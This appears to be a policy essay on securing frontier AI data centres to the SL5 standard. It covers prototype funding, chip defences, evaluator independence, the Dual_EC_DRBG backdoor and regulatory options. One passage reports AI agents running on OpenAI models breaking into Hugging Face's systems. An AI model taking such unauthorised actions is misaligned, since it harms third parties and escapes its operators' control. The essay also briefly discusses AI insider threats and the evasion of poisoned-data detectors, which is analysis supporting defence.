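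The fifth holds a catalogue of the controls in IL6, the Defense Department's cloud standard. IL6 combines several sets of rules, and later ones override earlier ones where they conflict, so a tool that works out the combined rules could save an engineer a lot of tedious comparison. The related web tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, is meant to let users add controls for specific concerns, such as an AI model acting as an insider threat or an untrusted construction firm. Two of its four options are still labelled "Placeholder 3" and "Placeholder 4".

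| Work | Stage |
|---|---|
| Agent gateway and meeting transcriber | Code published |
| Control catalogue | Published but unfinished |
| Mock data centre | In progress; no test results appear to be public |
| "Reference tech stack", a set of technologies meant to work together | In progress, according to the team's recruiter advertisement |
| Full-scale SL5 data centre | Planned for 2027 |

The published tools are therefore the easy part of the programme to copy. Labs would learn much more from the mock data centre, but for now they can copy very little of it unless they are working with the team.

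Another organisation, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post by multipliercg that recruits leaders for new security projects.

### The case for paying with public or charitable money

The economic argument for a nonprofit prototype is that a published design for an SL5 data centre would be a public good, because one lab's use of it leaves just as much for the others. A lab that developed the design would pay the full cost, though every lab could benefit from it, and no vendor would profit from giving it away. So the design won't exist unless a donor or government pays for it.

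The first premise holds when the work costs more than it is worth to any single lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that design and testing cost $30 million and the result is worth $10 million to each of five labs. Together the labs would gain $50 million, so the work is worth doing, but no lab would do it alone. If the design were worth $40 million to one lab, that lab would pay for it without help.

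The largest labs may well be in the second position. They plan data centres hundreds of times the size of the reported prototype, so they can afford to build a small one, and they are hiring people who could help. The duties in OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Data Center* include defining measurable security standards and ways to check that facilities meet them. Fluidstack, which builds AI data centres, advertises a similar post, *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer*, covering security from the outer perimeter to tamper detection on individual racks. Neither advertisement mentions SL5, and ordinary commercial sites need such people too, but both companies clearly intend to do much of this work themselves.

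Labs are less likely to publish what they learn, because publishing a design would reveal where the lab's defences are and let rivals use the work for free. If all five labs in the example did the work privately, they would spend $150 million on what one shared design could provide for $30 million. Smaller labs might not do it at all. Since the richest labs could probably manage alone, the stronger case for outside money is that it avoids duplication and reaches more labs.

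Labs could also share the cost. If five labs each contributed $6 million, they would cover the design and each end up $4 million better off. Each lab would prefer to let the other four pay, but in such a small group the others would easily notice a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum already collects money from its members, so a joint fund is a realistic alternative to a donor.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo argues that another reason labs spend too little on security is that a company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. (Nevo led RAND's 2024 report; Omer Nevo of Irregular is a different person.) If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A lab that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

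This is a good argument for public spending on security, but it also shows a limit of free designs. A lab that copies one must still pay for the building, and its researchers must still work under the rules. According to multipliercg, lab security teams want stronger protection but try to avoid slowing development. If lost speed is the main obstacle, a prototype will change little by only proving that SL5 is possible, but could change much more by finding a faster way to approve code.

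The second premise, about vendors, is too broad. At NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, companies help to build demonstrations for others to learn from. They sign research agreements, supply hardware, software or expertise, and help to produce guides for organisations that want to build their own versions (NCCoE, 2026). Companies have a commercial reason to take part, since a public demonstration can show customers that a product works.

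Vendors have much less reason to pay for a demonstration that their product is unnecessary, or that it fails when connected to a competitor's. An SL5 data centre combines chips, networks, walls and staff procedures, and many of the faults are likely to appear where these meet. No single vendor is responsible for those faults, so testing the whole system is the work most likely to need funding from a donor, a government or a group of labs.

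### What a prototype can do about chips

The most serious practical objection to a nonprofit prototype is that only chip makers can change the chips. The SL5 draft calls for security features that designers have to include before "tapeout", when a finished chip design goes to the factory, so a nonprofit can't add them to existing chips. Chip and computer makers also do their own research. At NIST's July workshop, Qualcomm and HPE both presented methods of protecting data during processing.

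The task force suggests two remedies for sequences of permitted operations that leak data. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's built-in software checks that tasks run in an approved order. A lab would need the chip maker's cooperation to adopt it. The other is to use only "fused kernels", which combine many small operations into a larger program that someone has checked as a whole. A lab can try these on chips it already owns, so a prototype could show how much they slow training and whether they work for interpretability research, in which scientists examine a model's internals and may want to run unusual programs.

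A nonprofit could also write and publish the tests that a chip has to pass. Under the draft, labs would check a sample of chips before accepting delivery, for example by confirming that the host computer can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned software. With published tests, every lab could run the same checks, and chip makers would know in advance what those checks were. This wouldn't give labs the chips they need, but it would make it harder to sell them chips that only appear to qualify.

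### A national research sprint

The main alternative is for the government to fund and direct the work. In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo calls for a national sprint of two to three years led by the White House. The Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies would each do part of the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite vulnerable software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund or join research on more secure hardware.

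Nevo wants that hardware to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which is unrelated to RAND's security levels. At level 5, engineers have shown that components work together in a realistic setting. This is a useful minimum for any reference technology, because a lab copying a device that works only on the bench would still have to do most of the difficult engineering.

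The sprint would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

A government has several advantages here that a nonprofit lacks. Its red teams could attack the pilots with software flaws that nobody outside the agencies knows about, and Nevo proposes holding such exercises quarterly. Agencies could release protective technology that they have so far kept to themselves. They could also afford a full-scale site, which Nevo thinks is unlikely to be built without government support. The SL5 team hopes to build one in 2027, which may test that view, although the team hasn't said publicly how large a site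 it means by "at scale".

The pilots might be a worse template for labs than a nonprofit's mock data centre. Besides testing equipment, they would run sensitive work for government clients and house models in an emergency if, after training, those models turned out to need protection. Operators can't let red teams break things freely in a building that holds real secrets, or show every lab's engineers around it. A mock data centre avoids both problems because it holds nothing worth stealing.

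After the export-control dispute of June 2026, a lab might hesitate to keep its best model in a government-owned building. It could still build its own version of a government design, so the research part of the sprint depends less on trust between labs and the government than the construction part does.

So far, the government's public work on data centre security consists mostly of documents. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations, but doesn't supply a working system. According to an August alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

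The two approaches would fit together reasonably well. A nonprofit could find the easy and obvious failures in a mock site, and the government could then attack an improved version with its best tools. The task force proposed research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA in its early plans, so the team has never expected to do everything alone.

### Who maintains it after the grant?

Grants typically pay for building a prototype, but it also needs people to repair it and retest it whenever the chips or software change. Electricity alone for a site that used 1–2 megawatts around the clock would cost about $700,000 to $1.4 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

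Security software is particularly dangerous to neglect. Exploiting known but unfixed flaws is among the first ways to steal model weights that RAND lists. If several labs copied the agent gateway and its maintainers stopped updating it, one unfixed flaw could expose all of those labs.

The SL5 team has at least planned for the upkeep of its standard. *SL5 Standards Lead*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, advertises a full-time post at $200,000 to $240,000 a year that includes maintaining the standard and managing new versions. The prototype seems to have no equivalent public plan.

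The team's interest in training founders suggests that a spin-off company could take over, but it would then have a product to sell. Labs could maintain their own copies, but this would duplicate work, which a shared design was supposed to avoid. NIST's centre of excellence already works with companies on demonstrations, and might be better suited to maintaining the test methods than to running a large working site. The SL5 draft already advises labs to keep the source code, build scripts and tests for custom-made components so that others can continue the work. The team could do the same for its own tools with little effort.

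### Does publishing a defence help attackers?

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner can then publish the design so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and doesn't have to rely on hiding a design that one disgruntled employee could reveal. This matters for SL5 because an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion can probably obtain the design of any building that hundreds of contractors worked on.

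The principle suits some defences better than others. A physical limit on the speed of outgoing data still works when attackers know about it, because knowing the limit doesn't help them exceed it. A tool that detects poisoned training data is much easier to defeat once published, because an attacker can run it privately and keep changing the poisoned text until the tool finds nothing.

A foreign state could also use a complete published design to build a replica, spend a year finding a way in, and then use the same method against every lab that had copied the design closely. Labs can reduce this risk by using different equipment to meet the same requirement, as the SL5 draft already requires for encryption devices. But each change makes the published test results less applicable, so the lab has to do more testing of its own.

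The list of ways the prototype failed is the hardest material to handle, because it would be the project's most useful output for both labs and attackers. Software companies usually tell the affected parties about a flaw first and publish it after those parties have had time to fix it. That works for a programming error but not for a weakness in a chip, which might remain in use for years.

The team will probably have to publish the general design and test methods but share detection tools and the details of failures only with labs it decides to trust. Its stated mission is to help US labs, but anyone can download a public design, including a Chinese lab that wants to keep American intelligence agencies out.

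## Who pays, and what independence requires

Security Level 5 may soon have to decide which labs can learn how its prototype failed. Any lab it turns away, and any official who relies on its standard, will want to know who pays the people making that decision. Such an organisation can depend too heavily on labs, donors or government. Avoiding dependence on one usually means depending more on another, because the work costs money and much of the knowledge belongs to someone else.

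### Where the money comes from

The Institute for Security and Technology set up the SL5 Task Force with support from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of work on risks from advanced AI, and its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The institute's annual report lists the funder but not the amount. It is also unclear who has funded Security Level 5 since it apparently left the institute.

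The institute itself has many more supporters. It thanks 27 named donors for 2025, plus some who chose to remain anonymous. The named donors include AWS, Meta, Microsoft, the security company Zscaler, the Hewlett Foundation, the German and Swiss foreign ministries and a Canadian government programme. The larger of the two totals in its financial summary is about $9.7 million, which is less than 1% of what the SL5 draft assumes an attacker could spend.

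A list of donors shows little about how much an organisation depends on any one of them. A common way to measure concentration is to square each donor's share of the total, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. An organisation with 27 equal donors would score 27. If one donor gave 74% and the other 26 gave 1% each, it would score 1.8, which would put it in much the same position as an organisation with two equal donors.

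Having a variety of funders also doesn't protect a project that only one of them supports. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, for instance, promised $3.2 million over two years for the institute's work on hospitals and water supplies. The institute presumably couldn't have spent that money on chip security if Coefficient Giving had stopped funding it.

RAND says it started its SL3 project on its own initiative and paid for it with gifts, grants and "income from operations". But RAND runs research centres for the US Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and some of its operating income probably comes from fees on government contracts.

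The nonprofits that test AI models have published more detail about their funding. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It seems to have been less strict in the past. A fundraising post by its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* mentions limits that excluded senior decision-makers and kept a category of funding below 50%.

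Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, accepts and discloses such donations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The companies gave nothing. The gifts were unrestricted and came from individuals, some of whom may worry about AI more than their employers do, so neither company could easily use them to direct Transluce's work. But many of the donors probably own shares in their employer, and a damaging report could cost them money.

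| Organisation or project | Who pays | What else it needs, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force, while at the institute | Coefficient Giving | Time and knowledge from lab engineers and former officials |
| RAND's SL3 framework | Donors and RAND's own income | Good relations with the government clients of RAND's other work |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Information from the same companies |
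| MITRE | Mainly US agencies | Classified information from those agencies |
| METR | Donors, excluding employees of frontier labs | Access to models, from the labs |
| Transluce | Donors, with 38% from employees of two labs in 2025 | Access to models, from the labs |

### What each kind of independence costs

METR's rule is expensive. METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab, as Barnes explained, so it competes for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world. It has also given up a source of money that may soon grow. Anthropic was preparing in November to sell its shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and a sale would make it easier for employees to turn shares into donations. Refusing that money makes METR more independent of the labs but more reliant on each remaining donor.

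An organisation could do without donors by charging customers or members for its work. It would then have a commercial interest in pleasing its customers, or members who expected some say in what it did. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't have to satisfy a foundation, but it would struggle to publish a finding that embarrassed all its members.

A nonprofit with a government contract can get clearances for its staff and a legitimate reason to see intelligence about foreign attackers. The SL5 Task Force had no such contract, so it had to write a vetting scheme that uses only records a private company can lawfully check. But if the task force had worked for the NSA under contract, a lab might reasonably have assumed that anything the lab admitted at a workshop would reach the NSA.

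A group could easily be completely independent of all three by taking no money from anyone with an interest in AI and having no friends at the labs or the agencies. But it would be nearly useless, because it could tell the labs and agencies little they didn't already know.

### Does nonprofit status make an organisation trustworthy?

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard economic argument for nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). When buyers can't easily judge a service, such as care for an elderly parent in another city, a business could cut corners and keep the savings. A nonprofit cannot distribute profits to owners, so it has less to gain from cheating. Security advice is also hard to judge, because a lab may not find out for years whether its defences work.

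Applied to AI security, the argument has four steps:

1. A nonprofit has no owners who profit when a lab follows its advice.
2. Without that profit, its staff have less reason to slant the advice.
3. Neither labs nor agencies control it, so neither can stop it from giving advice they dislike.
4. Both can therefore trust its advice more than they could trust a vendor's or each other's.

A nonprofit legally has no owners, which removes the motive to make money for them. But US tax law also treats trade associations as nonprofits, so a nonprofit can work entirely for an industry. Charities also pay salaries, and their staff care about their reputations and their next grant. An organisation whose purpose is to protect labs from the most capable states would have trouble raising money if it concluded that SL3 was enough.

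Coefficient Giving funds AI security partly because it believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A commenter in the forum discussion *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the groups evaluating those companies. Bak-Coleman asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures". Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, but argues that the structure still matters because independence also depends on what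 an outsider could reasonably believe.

The comparison with oil is a fair way to judge how the funding looks, but not which way it might bias the standard. A donor who fears AI might favour a standard strict enough to slow every lab down, while a donor with a stake in Anthropic might favour one that Anthropic could meet before its competitors. These motives partly conflict, and no public evidence shows that Coefficient Giving influenced any requirement in the SL5 draft, but Anthropic's competitors would still have good reason to ask whether it did.

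**Staff move between labs and nonprofits.** One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum coalition. Hedley used to work at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, which also gave money to the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025. People who have worked inside a lab know where its problems are likely to be, so a ban on hiring them would make a nonprofit less competent. A job offer from a lab is a bigger worry, because it gives nonprofit staff a reason to go easy on the lab now.

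The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A nonprofit could close most of these gaps with a longer disclosure form and a waiting period. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors, published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

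Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR staff would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. This is probably right, but people with the necessary skills live in a few cities and often know each other, so a strict rule might leave hardly anyone to do the work.

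**Labs can withdraw access.** I think this is the most damaging objection to the third step, and some direct evidence supports it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, they later said that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted.

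OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone for this to happen. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also described the pressure, which was unusually honest. But money had nothing to do with the pressure, so a rule against taking a lab's money would not have helped.

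The SL5 Task Force faces less of this pressure when writing a general standard than it would if it reported on one company's defences. No single lab can stop a general standard from being published. But everyone involved knows that the next version would be worse if several labs withdrew their engineers.

### RAND and Open Philanthropy

In late 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected model weights. Critics thought a wealthy donor worried about future catastrophes was steering policy away from present harms, and perhaps towards rules that would suit the largest labs.

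RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed and replied that it existed to give policymakers research and recommendations. Its president, Jason Matheny, told employees that the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for analyses.

If officials asked for the work, then Open Philanthropy did not simply pay for influence over the order. RAND's reply is less convincing on why it had so many people ready to help. A donor can affect policy without seeing a draft, by paying experts to study one question while others go unfunded. Officials who need advice quickly will then turn to the experts who are available.

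The advice may still have been good. Governments had neglected the theft of model weights, and someone had to pay for the first serious study of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but labs and officials still use the security levels from RAND's 2024 report, which also relied on gifts. They can read RAND's reasoning and reject it, so a second donor with different concerns would help most by funding studies that nobody has paid for.

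### The vulnerability catalogue

Dependence on government can be just as risky. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. CISA pays for the programme, and in April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run it would expire the next day.

CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and the catalogue kept running. But companies and governments worldwide had discovered that they relied on one American contract. Some members of the CVE board announced a separate foundation that could take over the programme. A few weeks later, the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been planning since before the contract nearly lapsed.

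The Institute for Security and Technology responded by proposing a Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would have a more powerful board drawn from several sectors and funding from more than one government. Congress has looked at the proposal while drafting legislation. The extension ran to March 2026, and the programme still appears to rely on CISA for funding.

Nobody accused CISA of trying to influence what was in the catalogue, but a funder can do a great deal of harm through delay or a budget dispute without wanting anything in return. A lab that built a data centre around an SL5 standard should therefore care whether the standard would survive the loss of its main donor. The last version would stay usable for longer than a catalogue that needs new entries every day, but it would gradually become outdated as chips and attacks changed.

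Having several funders would reduce this risk but slow some decisions. Twelve governments may take a year to agree on a budget that one agency could approve in a month. They may also want different things from the catalogue, especially when it lists a flaw that one of their intelligence services would prefer to keep using.

### The random-number standard

NIST learned in 2013 how much harm a secretive partner can do. Encryption uses random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four approved methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied two of its constants.

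Those constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number, but infeasible to work backwards from the result to the number. The method keeps a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply P by *s*. One coordinate of the result becomes the new secret, *t*.
2. Multiply Q by *t*. Most of one coordinate of the result becomes the random output.

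Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can take some output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and recover the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *t*P, because *d* × *t*Q = *t* × *d*Q. The method calculates *t*P in the first step of its next round, so the eavesdropper has the next secret and can predict every number that follows.

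Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they could not show that anybody knew *d*. NIST left the method in place until September 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, which it later removed. In 2015, the equipment maker Juniper found that an intruder had replaced Q in some of its firewalls, so the design probably helped somebody else spy on Juniper's customers.

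The episode hurt NIST even though the suspicion was about the NSA. In 2014, an outside committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice itself and reject it if necessary. As late as 2018, an international standards committee turned down two NSA ciphers, partly because delegates from allied countries did not believe the NSA's assurances.

NIST won back much of its reputation by working in public. It chose its newest encryption methods, designed to resist quantum computers, through an open competition in which researchers spent years attacking each other's entries. It published the first three standards in 2024.

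Unexplained advice isn't always bad. In the 1970s, the NSA helped design the internal tables of a cipher called DES and refused to explain them. Many people suspected a trap. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well, because the designers had already known about it. Without the reasons, outsiders could not tell in 1980 that this advice was honest, or in 2006 how Q had been chosen.

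The SL5 Task Force takes advice from people who learned about attackers in classified jobs, including a former NSA official, so it could face a version of this problem. Much of its standard is safer than Dual_EC was because a lab can check it. A limit on how fast data leaves a room works the same way whoever suggested it, and an engineer can test a shielded rack with a radio receiver. The advice deserves more suspicion when a lab has to accept a sealed device or an unexplained number. The task force should publish a reason for every number it sets, or say that it can't.

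### What assessors have obtained from the labs

The groups that assess AI models have negotiated with labs in more detail than any security nonprofit has publicly. A nonprofit checking a lab's SL5 defences would need similar permission to enter, ask questions and publish the answers.

METR's first pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI were informal, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and METR had no lasting promise of access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

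Ten days later, Anthropic offered much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had employee-like access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

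Most evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, starts in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means the company decides who moves up a tier while the evaluator is still writing.

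OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of them in unusual detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another, whose conditions thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
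|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models and data; OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may talk to |
| What the lab can remove | Narrowly defined confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
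| What the assessor can say about it | May publicly question redactions | May disclose refused requests, and redactions that meaningfully affected its conclusions | May explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes a whistleblower's account hard to use. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Current employees may be careful about what they say to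 Apollo, whatever its contract allows.

Critics called the pilots a retreat from the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the teams' members. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but Transluce confirmed in its announcement that OpenAI approves its staff, and wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

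Goodfire, one of the four, is a company whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its work may well make the models safer, but it resembles consulting more than inspection.

### How much a right to publish is worth

METR tested the value of publication rights in November under an older agreement with Anthropic, separate from the new one. It spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and its report included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

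METR's conclusions remained in the published text. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early warning threshold by July, a statement that a company with full editorial control would have been tempted to cut. METR agreed, however, that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models at the time were low.

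Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders need to see the evidence because the science of AI risk is too young for anyone to rely on an expert's private judgement. The argument is strong for evidence about how models behave, but weaker for security, where the evidence might be a list of working ways into a data centre. A security assessor could publish its methods, the security level the lab reached and the number of serious problems still open, and keep the rest confidential until the lab had fixed the problems.

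Someone with power should still see the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can put pressure on executives, but it is part of OpenAI's governing structure. A security nonprofit could instead send its full report to officials with clearances, but after the export-control dispute in June, a lab might refuse access to a nonprofit that planned to do so.

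### Choosing safeguards

A rule against taking money from labs is simple and easy for outsiders to check. It deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it leaves labs in control of access and makes the remaining donors more important. According to METR, it takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. This support is useful to a research group, and a company can withdraw it at any time.

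Disclosure costs the least. To be useful, it should include the amount of funding for each project, as Transluce does for its total revenue, and donors' investments in labs. Readers could then judge how much to discount the SL5 standard because of its funding, but disclosure wouldn't make work on the standard any more independent. A nonprofit that discloses that all its money comes from one donor might still have to close if that donor leaves.

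Mixed funding makes it easier to survive that loss, provided the funders are really separate. Three foundations that rely on the same few technology fortunes would probably all cut back after a stock market crash. The Health Effects Institute has a better mixture because its two funders, the government and the car industry, want different answers. Labs and agencies could fund SL5 work in a similar way. If they committed the money for five years and let an independent board spend it, neither could cut funding over an unwelcome finding until the next round of negotiations.

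Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has worked out a lasting way to pay evaluators. A joint fund would also help with that problem, but it needs labs and agencies to agree, which they would have found difficult in 2026. A charity can start quickly with one donor's money, as the SL5 work more or less did.

For an organisation that inspects individual labs, the right to publish matters more than any of the funding rules, because it is the only one of these safeguards that directly limits what a lab can hide. Both this right and the right to report refused access should be in the contract before the inspectors arrive. Funding matters more for an organisation that writes a general standard, because it doesn't need access to labs but does need income through the years between a draft and a finished building.

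## How intermediaries differ from regulators, and how a voluntary standard can become binding

A lab can agree with the whole SL5 standard and still not follow it, because the SL5 Task Force can't fine the lab, inspect its buildings or stop it from training models. A regulator can do these things if the law allows it. In the US, for example, nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the plants, fines operators and can take the licence away.

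The NRC must publish proposed rules for comment and estimate what they would cost. An operator that thinks a decision is unlawful can challenge it in court. The president appoints the commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can rewrite the law they apply. The SL5 Task Force also asks for comments, but it is free to ignore them, and a lab that dislikes a requirement has nowhere to appeal. The lack of these checks does little harm while the standard is voluntary, but it would be a serious problem if a contract or law required labs to follow it.

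Officials with legal power don't always follow this kind of procedure. The Commerce Department, for example, never published its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Legal power can also lapse. CISA has been unable to enforce the federal security rules for chemical plants since Congress let the law behind them expire in 2023.

### RAND's comparison of security regimes

In a 2025 RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared the security rules for nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors. They looked at why each regime began, who ran it and how it got companies to comply. They found little public data on how secure the companies became, so they could not say which regime protects best, and their ratings of the options for AI are informed judgements.

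They concluded that a regime needs four elements: leadership with enough authority and staff, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Most of the regimes had trouble with at least one:

- **Leadership.** The health-record rules cover more than a million organisations. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while complaints rose.
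- **Requirements.** A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.
- **Verification.** The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for themselves. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found missing basics such as multifactor login.
- **Enforcement.** Electricity companies had shared standards for decades, but some did not fully follow them while they were voluntary.

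An intermediary such as the SL5 Task Force can write requirements and perhaps publish tests for checking compliance, but someone else has to enforce the requirements.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four options for AI. Congress could pass a law with mandatory standards. The government could refuse to buy models from labs that lack a security authorisation. Labs could form a consortium that certifies its members. Labs could also regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence and testing.

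| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Under the first option, a restructured CAISI would sort labs by how much computing they use to train models and inspect the largest most closely. For the worst failures, the example fines start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would reach that cap after 38 days.

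RAND's report describes this option as setting the highest security bar, yet the example aims only at SL3 and SL4. Under the second option, labs whose models handle secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. The targets differ because a customer can ask for something nobody sells yet and wait for a supplier to offer it, while a law demanding the same thing would put every lab in breach at once. The law's advantage is that it would cover every lab with a high-risk model, including those that don't want government work.

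Industry certification gets a medium-low rating because the consortium would have to persuade labs to join, which gives it a reason to write a standard that most labs can easily meet. A lab that stayed out would risk only its reputation. The consortium would also have to publish its members' failures, which could discourage other labs from joining.

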